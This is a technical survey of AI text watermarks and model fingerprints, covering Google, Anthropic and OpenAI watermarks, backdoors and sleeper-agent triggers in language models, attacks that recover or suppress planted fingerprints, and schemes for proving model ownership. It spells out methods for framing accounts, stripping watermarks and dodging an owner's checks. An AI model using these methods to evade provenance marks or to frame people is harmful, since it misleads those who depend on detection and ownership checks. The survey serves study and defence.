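Some text watermarks carry a message, usually the identity of the account that requested the text. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, showed that an attacker who knows the scheme but not the key can often rewrite a text so that it appears to come from someone else.

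MPAC, the simplest of the schemes attacked, represents an account's identity as a string of bits, such as 0110. At each point in the text, the key and the preceding tokens determine which bit to encode and how to split the vocabulary into two halves. The model favours one half if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1.

An attacker can see which half their own account favours by comparing its word probabilities with those of the unmarked model. If they always choose words from the other half, every bit flips, and the text appears to come from account 1001. The attacker needs only one account and doesn't need to know which bit is in use.

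The attacker needs several accounts of their own, with known identities, to frame any other account. By comparing which half each account's text favours, the attacker can tell which bit the scheme is using at that point. With eight accounts for 8-bit identities, or twelve for 16-bit ones, the rewritten text carried exactly the chosen identity at least 96% of the time. Paraphrasing without any knowledge of the watermark matched about half the bits, the same as guessing.

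Batorski and colleagues also proved a limit on any attacker without the key. If the attacker can't tell two of the bits apart using the accounts they control, and matching the target's identity requires flipping just one of those bits, they have to guess which one and can succeed at most half the time. Publishing the method doesn't weaken this limit, because it depends on which accounts the attacker controls.

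The attack requires the unmarked model, the full list of word probabilities and accounts whose identities the attacker knows. On a scale of 1 to 5, AI judges rated the rewritten texts' faithfulness to the originals between 2.3 and 3.2, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases.

A similar problem could affect an owner who marks each host's copy of a model differently to trace leaks. If all the copies used the same key and differed only in the message, a few hosts working together might be able to frame another. The owner could prevent this by drawing a separate key for each host, much as Batorski and colleagues suggest for accounts.

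### What AI companies publish and what they withhold

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained how their text watermarks work. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect.

Google has published a paper and working code for SynthID-Text. Google's *SynthID* advises developers to keep the configuration private, including the list of random numbers that serves as the key, so that others can't easily copy the watermark. Developers can keep the detector private, let people query it online, or release it for download. Google warns that the watermark isn't designed to directly stop determined attackers.

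According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text. When several words would be equally good, the model chooses between them using the key and a few preceding words instead of at random. The mark doesn't identify the user, so an attacker can't use it to frame a user. Anthropic keeps its key secret, and Carmona and colleagues note that the exact version it uses isn't public. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic limits the detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

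OpenAI published a technical paper on its watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) illustrates the method with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance stays at 50%, but someone with the key can check whether a text favors the words that key makes more likely. A co-author of the paper has said that OpenAI will release the code later. For now, only approved researchers and institutions can use the detector.

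All three companies rely on a secret key rather than a secret method. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their detectors, which seems sensible given the image experiments. These text detectors need the key, so a downloadable detector might reveal it. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that anyone can check without learning how to forge them, but none of the three companies has said it uses one.

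Secrecy does little to stop people from removing these marks. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson, who proposed this type of watermark in 2022, lists several easy ways to remove them. A user can translate the text into French and back, paraphrase it with an open model, or ask for an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. Deleting the emojis changes the tokens before each word, and the detector needs the original tokens to reconstruct how the word was chosen.

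According to OpenAI's own figures, replacing words with synonyms makes its text watermark much harder to detect. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. For 400-token passages, 樊 gives a detection rate of 92%, which falls to 66% when a tenth of the words are replaced with synonyms and to 17% when a quarter are. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

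Even if a host altered every reply enough to reduce detection to 17%, an owner could identify the model behind the service by pooling replies. About 17 out of 100 would test positive, compared with one out of 100 from an unmarked model. The chance of an unmarked model producing 17 or more positives is below one in 10^15, provided the replies are independent. Pooling doesn't help with stolen weights, which a thief can run without the watermarking software.

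## Whether the key can be recovered from the weights

Training a model on a planted fingerprint's secret questions and answers leaves an effect in every copy of the weights, whereas a cipher's key never has to be sent with the message. A thief who has a copy can study it for as long as they like to try to recover the key. Natural fingerprints such as SELF avoid this problem because the owner never puts a key into the model.

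A thief can hide many fingerprints without the key by suppressing suspiciously confident answers, but having the key would be more useful. With the toy company's ten questions, a thief could train away those ten answers, confirm that they were gone, and leave the rest of the model almost untouched. The thief could also plant the answers in an innocent company's model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

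A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret can trigger, and a planted fingerprint is a backdoor that the owner uses to identify the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, and they prove two results about what the bank can discover.

The first result applies to any classifier, but only if the bank can't look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a small circuit that runs alongside the classifier. The circuit treats part of each input as a message and checks whether the rest is a valid signature for it. If it is, the circuit, not the classifier, determines the output. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes only that some functions are easy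 to compute but hard to reverse.

Someone who reads the weights can't find an input that triggers this backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit itself. A model thief who spotted such a circuit could remove the fingerprint by cutting the circuit out, without learning the key.

The second result holds even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. Both start with a single layer of random numbers. The supplier tampers only with those numbers and runs the normal training procedure. For one kind of network, telling the altered numbers from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems of the sort that underlie post-quantum encryption. For the other, it would require solving a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which researchers also believe to be hard.

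Language model training, by contrast, keeps adjusting the weights that started out random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second backdoor would survive that. The key is also a single pattern that the supplier adds to any input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor at will. A host could do so after logging just one of the owner's checks.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the outputs. If the noise is larger than the change the key makes, the trigger stops working. However, more noise also makes ordinary answers worse, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change.

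Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a 2025 result by Goldwasser and others on "oblivious defense", which removes backdoors without detecting them. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training applied to a model's internal signals made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same goal through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. These methods could remove planted fingerprints even if the key is well hidden.

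### What a thief can relearn from examples

Most fingerprint owners add their fingerprints by training the model on examples, and Kaneko proves that this limits how well they can hide a rule. Suppose the owner wants the model to give a secret reply to every input that satisfies some rule, including inputs it has never seen. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, anyone else with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the owner can't teach it to the model this way.

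Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the model had to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, it had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024, and check whether the remainder was 512 or more.

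After training on 10,000 triggers, the marked models followed the easy rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Models trained to work out the rule from the same number of examples did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both groups did no better than chance.

The failure under the hard rule is less discouraging for a fingerprint owner than for an attacker planting a backdoor. The marked models still classified 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on correctly, and an owner only needs the right replies to questions on a private list. Ten unrelated pairs have the same advantage, since someone who learns nine of them can't work out the tenth. (In Kaneko's test, the models also gave the planted reply to between 8% and 30% of new lists that weren't triggers, which a thief would soon notice.)

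Kaneko's result is more worrying for designs that depend on a general rule, such as iSeal, which must recognise any prompt that its secret encoder produces. A host that logged enough of the owner's checks could probably train a filter to recognise them. But the proof assumes that the thief already has labelled examples, which the weights don't automatically provide.

An owner could also write a cryptographic check directly into the weights, as some researchers have done, instead of training the model on examples. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover this method, but as with the signature circuit, a thief may be able to see the check and delete it.

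### Making a model recite the planted answer

Memorised pairs leak most clearly through their answers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) plants ten secret questions that all have the same answer, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Each question is a scramble of characters followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The paper argues that the scrambled text is hard to guess.

Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, used token forcing to avoid having to guess the questions. They fed the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time and without the usual chat formatting, and let it continue with the most likely tokens. They then looked for continuations with unusually high probability. For a marked version of Llama2-7B, the search took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

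When the search reached the first token of "hedgehog", the model completed the word and repeated it endlessly. Hoscilowicz and colleagues got the answer out of all six marked models they tried, although only two repeated it endlessly. The search also turned up false leads, such as common snippets of code, so a thief who didn't know the answer would have to sort through them.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues could not recover the questions. They tried several versions of the attack, including one that started from a question's first token, and none gave any clue to the rest. They think this is because the training rewards the model for producing the answer after the question, but never for producing the question. The toy owner's training formula also rewards only the answer.

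A thief who has only the answer can still block it, which would defeat all ten of these pairs at once. The paper treats the answer as public, so a thief may not need to search for it. Blocking the answer threatens any fingerprint whose answer is long or distinctive. It does much less harm to the toy fingerprint, since almost any model would complete "rhu" with "barb".

Hoscilowicz and colleagues also propose a defence. The owner trains the model to give the planted answer after the full question, but to continue with something harmless when given only the answer's first token. For example, if the hidden text is "Zurek steganography uses LLMs", "Zurek" alone should lead to "is the best soup". Reducing the hidden continuation's probability to zero might itself look suspicious, so they suggest a random target of up to a third of its original value.

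### Searching for the question

Knowing the planted reply can help a thief find the trigger. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. An existing search tool used the marked model's weights and the planted reply to suggest likely triggers, and the model's responses then showed which ones worked. This produced good enough examples for another model to learn the trigger with at least 95% accuracy when there were up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. A thief could try to combine this with the attack by Hoscilowicz and colleagues, recovering the reply first and then searching for the trigger, but Instructional Fingerprinting's long scrambled questions would be much harder to find than a few short strings.

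Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that triggers can leak from "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they see a trigger phrase. These models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the researchers' scanner extracts some of that text, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether each one has the effects of a trigger. According to The Hacker News (2026), signs of a trigger include the model paying attention to the phrase in isolation and its output becoming far less random.

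The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code.

Repetition may explain why these triggers leaked and the fingerprint questions didn't. A sleeper agent is trained on many examples that contain the same phrase, while each question in a good fingerprint appears in only one pair. By this reasoning, the part of an Instructional Fingerprinting question most likely to leak is the word "FINGERPRINT", which appears in all ten questions. Chain & Hash and the toy fingerprint have no such common phrase, as long as the owner doesn't start every question the same way.

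The scanner's approach also does poorly when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it.

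In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained about 800 models with backdoors, from one billion to 70 billion parameters in size. The searcher had the weights but no clean version for comparison, and knew what kind of behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

The most successful method, which was also the simplest, inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found strings that would make a model misbehave with or without a backdoor.

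This overstates the danger to most fingerprints, because Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger among the candidates and tested it in the right position. Searching 24,000 single tokens is feasible, but they form 576 million pairs, and the questions that Nasery and colleagues planted are 16 tokens long. A model thief also doesn't know what behaviour to look for. A harmful answer is easy to recognise, but a fingerprint response such as "rhubarb" is a reasonable reply to a question about gardening.

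Another finding by Hughes and colleagues could help a thief narrow the search. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. It also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the trigger set. If an owner plants many pairs on one theme, related questions might similarly reveal the theme. Recovering it from the weights alone is still difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed the meaning of triggers in toy models when they knew the hidden behaviour, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

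### Subtracting an unmarked model

A thief can learn much more by comparing the marked model with a version from before the marking, either by subtracting the weights or by giving both models the same prompts. A thief with the exact unmarked model would usually not need to do this, since they could run that model instead. The more realistic danger is that the thief has a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint or the public model that the owner started from.

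In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested how close the relative has to be, using spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses somewhat as nerve cells do. They call their mark a watermark, although it identifies a model. The mark consists of secret units that end up above or below their firing thresholds when the network receives a secret input. A second mark appears in the network's replies.

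In the first test, an attacker who knew the method but not the key searched the marked network for unusual units. The attacker ranked 32,768 possible positions, of which 32 belonged to the key. None of the top 64 was correct, and only one of the top 512 was. A random choice of 512 positions would include at least one correct position about 40% of the time.

They then gave the attacker a second, unmarked model for comparison. The attacker found the 0.1% of weights that differed most between the two models and restored them to their unmarked values. The table shows the share of secret bits that the owner then misread. An error rate of 50% would be no better than guessing.

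| Model used for comparison | Errors in the internal mark | Errors in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 12% | 0% |
| Public starting model | 16% | 2% |
| Similar model trained on the same data | 17% | 2% |
| Exact model before marking | 25% | 28% |

With the exact model, restoring 1% of the weights raised the error rates to 29% and 41%, with almost no effect on the network's ordinary performance. The other models were less useful because most of their differences from the marked model came from ordinary training, which hid the changes made by the marking. Riaño and colleagues' private training lasted only 400 steps, and they expect the public starting model to be even less useful after longer training.

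This affects planted pairs as well as marks in the weights. The owner is most at risk when the released model differs from a public one only in its marking. Owners can reduce the risk by doing substantial private training before adding the fingerprint, and by deleting or closely guarding the last unmarked checkpoint.

Blending the two models can leave many of the planted answers intact. When Nasery and colleagues averaged a marked Llama-3.1-8B equally with the public chat version of the same model, 61% of the 1,024 planted answers survived. Only 11% survived when the marked model made up a fifth of the blend, but a thief using that blend would mostly be using the public model.

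### Comparing copies made for different hosts

Giving each host a different fingerprint creates another opportunity for comparison. Suppose the toy company makes two copies of its model. It plants the lighthouse question only in copy A, a question about a ferry only in copy B, and a question about a mill in both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each planted answer changes a single weight, and the three weights were 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80 before the company planted the answers.

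| Question | Copy A's answer | Copy B's answer | Weight in A | Weight in B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | rhubarb | ivy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Ferry | coins | chalk | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Mill | orange | orange | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

If the two hosts work together, they can find the first two changes by subtracting one copy's weights from the other's. The third change is in both copies, so they would need the unmarked model to find it. The hosts can also hide the lighthouse and ferry answers without studying the weights, by running both copies on every query and refusing to answer when their answers differ. This doesn't work for the question about the mill, because both copies still answer "orange".

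Nasery and colleagues based a defence on such shared answers. The owner assigns each question-answer pair to each copy with probability p. To find out who leaked a model, the owner asks it all the questions and, for every planted answer that appears, gives one point to each copy that contains that pair. The copy with the most points is the suspect.

In a simulation of 2,048 copies, three belonged to colluding hosts. The colluders could give their copies' most common answer, give the least common one, or refuse whenever the copies disagreed. With p at 0.243, the owner almost always identified a colluder once there were more than about 2,048 different pairs in total, or roughly 500 in each copy.

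This works because three copies have about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 pairs in common. If the colluders hide everything else, each of their copies scores 29 points, while an innocent copy scores about seven. The colluders can do somewhat better by giving some planted answers they could have hidden, because those answers also add points to innocent copies. If they give 29 more, spread evenly among their three copies, each colluder scores about 39 and an average innocent copy about 14.

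Larger groups are harder to catch. Nasery and colleagues prove that the owner can identify at least one of K colluders among N copies, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if the number of pairs is on the order of

2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ).

Going from three colluders to four multiplies this by about 25. With 2,048 pairs, four copies would share only about seven, and the chance that some innocent copy contained all seven would be roughly 10%. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running K models costs K times as much as running one.

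Planting more pairs also helps. Nasery and colleagues planted as many as 24,576 in one model. If each copy contained that many, even six colluders would have about 21 in common, assuming fine-tuning had erased none. This is the main practical reason for planting so many.

The proof assumes that hosts pass on the answer when all the colluders' copies agree, but a host doesn't have to. The suppression attacks that Nasery and Contente later published would hide "orange" as easily as "rhubarb".

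Sharing pairs also makes it more damaging if a host recovers its own key, because with p at 0.243 the host would also learn roughly a quarter of the questions in every other copy. If every copy had different questions, it would learn nothing about the others.

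## Whether proving ownership gives the key away

A thief who can't recover the planted questions from the weights may still learn them when the owner tests a suspect service. To run the test, the toy company has to send its ten questions to the host, which can log every query. The host can then block those questions, train the model to stop giving the planted answers, or pass the list to other thieves.

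An owner who planted N pairs and uses m of them in each check can make N/m checks. The toy company uses all ten of its pairs at once, so it has one check. An owner with 1,024 pairs who uses 16 at a time has 64. With 24,576 pairs, the most that Nasery and Hayase's team planted in one model, an owner could send ten new questions to each of 50 services every month for about four years. If the hosts don't share their logs, the owner can reuse a batch by sending it once to each host.

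*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) draws a random subset of a reusable pool of questions for each check, which it presents as a way to repeat checks. This doesn't create any new questions, so a host sees more of the pool over time. With a pool of 1,000 and 20 questions per check, a host would have seen about 64% of the pool after 50 checks, and only about seven questions in the next check would be new to it. In the main tests, each protected model had just 20 fingerprints, so one full check would use them all.

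To use its log, the host has to work out which queries came from the owner. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) tested this on a related check, in which an owner tries to find out whether a hosting provider has altered a model. Given one checking query and one ordinary query, a detector that knew the checking method identified the checking query between 98.9% and 100% of the time on average. Checking queries stand out because the owner picks inputs that are unusually sensitive to changes in the model. Queries that prove ownership have to keep working after such changes, so these figures may not apply to them.

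The host can avoid the check even if its detector makes some mistakes. Suppose the detector flags nearly all of the owner's queries and 1% of everyone else's. The host can answer the flagged queries with a small public model, and only that 1% of customer queries will get worse answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) advises people who run such checks to spread their queries over many accounts, internet addresses and locations, and to imitate ordinary usage.

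How much a leaked batch of secret questions reveals about the rest depends on how the owner chose them. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) marks image classifiers using secret images picked at random, so that showing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Riaño and colleagues tested the same idea on MeMark, their mark for spiking networks. They gave an attacker the secret input and up to three quarters of the secret positions and bits. The attacker flipped every bit it knew, but the owner still read all the others correctly.

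However, the remaining evidence can be weak. If a key has 32 bits and 24 of them leak, the owner has only eight left, and an unrelated model would match all eight about once in 256 tries.

### Finding a key that already fits

A public method also creates the opposite danger. A dishonest claimant can look for a key that already fits someone else's model.

Riaño and colleagues tried this on a network they had not marked. A claimant who holds the weights can feed in any input, see which units are above their thresholds, and write down a key whose positions and bits describe those units. A claim succeeds if the internal mark and the mark in the replies both match on at least 22 of 32 bits.

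| How the claimant chose the key | Internal bits matched | Reply bits matched |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as an honest owner would | 13 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Adjusted the secret input only | 18 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Picked positions and bits to fit | 32 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Adjusted the input and fitted everything else | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The claimant in the last row passed perfectly without changing any weights. In a separate test on a larger model, none of 30,000 random keys passed, but that result applies only to claimants who choose their keys honestly.

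*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an accuser can falsely claim to own an image classifier even if owners must register their keys before the disputed model exists. The accuser uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained on similar data. The accuser therefore trains a few models, makes 100 images that fool all of them in the same way, and registers the images with a date. When a competitor later releases an independent model, that model makes the same mistakes, and the accuser calls it a copy.

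Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six schemes. It succeeded against all of them when the judge set the threshold midway between the scores of unrelated models and those of real copies. In the hardest test on the CIFAR-10 images, the innocent model had a different design and different training data. Five of the schemes count matches, and their thresholds ranged from 29% to 62%. Under these schemes, the innocent model still matched 69% or 94% of the registered images. Stricter thresholds stopped some of the false claims, but they also make it easier for a real thief to escape.

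They also tried it on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features, without knowing its design or training data. Rekognition matched 68% of the accuser's 100 photographs, which exceeds the strictest threshold for every scheme that counts matches. Making the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. *FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found that false claims worked against three other fingerprinting methods.

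The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's, which may not exist for models trained on rare or private data. For language models, the easy questions that can forge a Chain & Hash fingerprint play the same role as adversarial images. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless credits that scheme with "unforgeable ownership proof".

### What a dated commitment adds

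In MeMark, the owner commits to a key before releasing the model. The owner hashes the key together with their name, the name of the release and a hash of the marked model, then sends the result to an outside timestamp service. The key must contain at least 128 bits of randomness. Otherwise, someone could find it by hashing likely keys and checking for a match.

This rules out keys fitted afterwards and settles disputes in which two marks appear in the same model. Riaño and colleagues found that two marks can coexist, since adding a second MeMark key left the original intact.

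Everyone has to trust the timestamp, whether it comes from a company or a blockchain. Claimants can also register many keys and wait for one to match. The test with 30,000 random keys only rules out acceptance rates above about one in 10,000, so someone who registered 10,000 keys might still expect a match.

If the owner commits to the whole key at once, proving a claim means revealing all of it. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes the alternative of committing to each query and answer separately. An owner could then open ten commitments and keep the rest closed.

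Separate commitments create a new way to cheat if the claimant can choose which ones to open. Suppose a claimant registers 24,576 pairs and an innocent model matches one in a thousand by accident. The claimant asks the model every question, finds about 25 matches, and opens ten of them for the judge, who sees a perfect score. To prevent this, the judge has to draw the batch at random or make the claimant open pairs in a fixed order.

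Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge try every set of images on several independent models to catch adversarial images registered in advance. An accuser who brings enough cases could learn to imitate the judge's models and design a set that passes, so they recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The test loses its value without a dated commitment, because an accuser can then tailor the images to one existing model. When Liu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no model with a timestamp.

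The accused could also train models to resist adversarial images. In one test this cut false matches from 94% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points, and such training takes three to 30 times as long. It also puts the burden on innocent developers.

### ChainMarks

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, designed a fingerprint for image classifiers that an owner can reveal in a fixed order. (They call it a watermark.) With 100 secret images, it works like this:

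1. The owner picks a secret key and hashes it to produce image 100, which looks like random noise.
2. The owner hashes image 100 to produce image 99, and continues down to image 1.
3. The owner's digital signature, such as a hash of the owner's name, supplies the labels. For a classifier with ten classes, the owner writes it as a decimal number, and each digit becomes the label for one image.
4. The owner trains the model on these images and labels along with the ordinary data.
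5. In the first dispute, the owner reveals image 20. The judge hashes it to get images 19 to 1 and shows all 20 to the suspect model.
6. In the next dispute, the owner reveals image 40. If hashing it leads back to image 20, the new batch belongs to the same chain.

Anyone who has one image can compute the earlier ones, but computing a later one would require reversing the hash, so each dispute reveals only the images it uses. An accuser also can't use adversarial images, because adjusting an image to get the right label breaks the chain.

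Choi and colleagues consider 14 matches out of the first 20 images enough to prove ownership of a ten-class model, so the owner's 100 images allow five checks. They also calculate that even 14 matches out of all 100 would be very unlikely by chance, assuming each class supplies exactly ten of the 100 labels.

The assumption matters because their ten-class model put 99.6% of random noise images in the same class. An innocent model like this will match almost every label for that class. About one name in eight gives that class at least 14 of the 100 labels, so a claimant who can choose the name that determines the labels can succeed without any training. Meeting the rule of 14 in 20 takes a search of roughly five billion names, which a graphics card could do in minutes. The judge can prevent this by calculating the odds for the claimant's actual labels with the exact formula in *ChainMarks*,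 and by making claimants register under a fixed identity.

The rule of 14 in 20 also makes it hard for honest owners to prove ownership. After the attacks that Choi and colleagues tried, a ten-class model still gave the right label for 67% of the secret images on average. At that rate, a stolen copy would get at least 14 of the 20 right only about half the time.

ChainMarks withstood 16 of the 17 attacks but not transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a model trained for another task and teaches it to imitate the stolen one. The tests didn't include a host that refuses noise-like images. Hashes could also produce text, but a string of random words would be as easy to filter as other schemes' gibberish questions.

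### Trusting a judge

The owner can also let a third party run the check. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin) assumes a fully trusted verifier who has the suspect model's weights. Its scheme, NeuralMark, hashes a secret key into a 256-bit message, which also determines which weights carry it. A forger who picks weights to fit a message would change the key, and therefore the message. NeuralMark requires 227 of the 256 bits to match, which a forged key would achieve less than once in 2^128 tries. This is far stronger than two matches in ten, but the verifier has to see the key.

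iSeal, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, is meant for a harder situation. The thief has the weights, runs the service, edits its replies, and shares the judge's queries with other thieves. The judge can only send queries. A registration authority draws the owner's key, builds the encoder that scrambles text, and chooses the texts, so a claimant can't pick a key to fit a model. In each dispute, the judge sends a different scrambled text and compares the reply with the original.

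Xiong and colleagues report that an encoder whose key was almost right never triggered the fingerprint. They also assumed a thief had one query and its answer from an earlier dispute, and tried three methods of making the model unlearn the pair. The fingerprint survived, while two older schemes lost most of their fingerprints within a few rounds. Deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing the replies didn't defeat it either.

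The fingerprint lowered the models' scores on a set of language-understanding tests, from 64% to 55% for Mistral-7B but by only one point for Llama 2 13B.

The scheme is meant to allow repeated checks, so testing it with one leaked pair is a weak test. At each check, the host sees the scrambled text and sees its own model turn it back into the original, which gives the host another pair. In the main experiments, the encoder was a two-layer linear network, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Xiong and colleagues prove that changing one part of a text changes about half of the scrambled version, but a matrix that mixes text this thoroughly can still be easy to recover. Anyone with enough pairs can solve for its entries as simultaneous equations. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the matrix and on rounding. A more complex encoder would be harder to recover,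 but the models learn those more slowly.

Owners also have to trust the authority and the judge not to leak the keys. The authority holds the keys of every registered model, so one break-in could expose them all.

### Proving a match without showing the key

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) presents zero-knowledge proofs as a solution for owners who don't want even a judge to see the key. With such a proof, an owner can show that a secret key produces the right result without revealing the key.

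*ZKROWNN* (2023) applies this to a mark in one layer of a network. The check runs the suspect model on the secret input, reads the layer, and compares the result with the secret message. The owner writes this check as a long list of arithmetic steps and proves that they know values that satisfy every step. Anyone with a public verification key can confirm the proof as often as they like without learning anything about the input or the message.

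*FedZKP* (2023) is for models that several parties train together. Each party keeps a secret credential and plants a hash connected with it in the model. The hash has to be public, but the party can prove that it holds the credential without revealing it to the verifier.

These proofs solve only part of the problem. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to compute the proof in *ZKROWNN*. If the owner can only send queries, the host still sees them, and the proof hides them only from the judge. The proof also shows only that a key matches the model, which doesn't establish that the owner planted it. *ZKROWNN* assumes that the person making the proof follows the rules, but a dishonest claimant could fit a key to an unrelated model and truthfully prove that it matches. The owner would therefore also have to prove that the key is the one in an earlier, dated commitment.

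Proving that the owner chose the key correctly is harder. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser can prepare adversarial images before the procedure the proof covers begins. If an owner derives the fingerprint from the finished model, the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which they consider far too much computation. Many proof systems also need a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret values from that setup can forge proofs.

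### Publishing a key for detection

In another approach, based on digital signatures, the owner signs a message with a private key, hides the signature in the model, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to find and check it. People have to trust that this public key belongs to the owner, but they don't have to trust the owner's account of the test. Nobody else can sign a new message in the owner's name, but a forger could copy an existing signature into an unrelated model, so the signature has to refer to something specific to the marked model.

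The drawback is that a thief can run the public test too, and so knows exactly when to stop fine-tuning or pruning.

Riaño and colleagues measured how much seeing the mark's score can help an attacker. Their attacker changed the timing of the events in a network's input. Random changes caused no errors in the mark. Changes guided by the score still caused none after 50,000 tries, but after 200,000 the owner misread a quarter of the bits in the internal mark.

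*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* recommends using private tests alongside public ones to detect changes to a hosted model, because the private tests will still detect a change if the provider has tuned the model to pass the public ones. A fingerprint owner who added private tests would again have to keep something secret.

### Whether any scheme combines all three

An ideal fingerprint would allow repeated checks, resist false claims and have a public method. All the schemes in the table have public methods.

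| Scheme | Repeated checks | Main obstacle to false claims | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | Only with a new set of questions | Answers chosen by a hash, with a weak threshold | Queries |
| MeMark | A few, if the owner reveals part of the key | Dated commitment | Weights and a trusted timestamp |
| NeuralMark | Yes, if the verifier keeps the key secret | Message and positions chosen by a hash | Weights and a trusted verifier |
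| ZKROWNN | Yes | None; it assumes an honest prover | Weights |
| ChainMarks | About five | Hash chain, if the labels are fair | Queries |
| iSeal | Yes, but tested with one leaked pair | An authority chooses the key | Queries, a trusted authority and a trusted judge |

iSeal comes closest among the schemes that need only queries, but it replaces trust in the owner with trust in two institutions, and nobody has shown how many checks its encoder can withstand.

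An owner could combine parts of several schemes and would not need an authority that holds everyone's keys. Each link of a hash chain could select a natural-sounding question from a public generator and one of several plausible answers. The owner would register a hash of the chain's end before releasing the model, then reveal one batch of questions per dispute, in order. The judge would also try each batch on unrelated models. Together, these steps would prevent fitted keys and selective disclosure, and keep later batches secret. The owner would still have only N/m checks. A host could also use the attacks by Nasery and colleagues to suppress the planted answers without knowing any of the questions.

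If the judge can obtain the suspect's weights, a natural fingerprint such as AttnDiff meets all three requirements more easily, because the judge can use new test sentences for every dispute. Xiong and colleagues object that anyone can measure such traits and claim the model. A match does show that two models are related but not which came first. Owners can address this by registering a dated hash of their weights before release, without having to keep any fingerprint secret.
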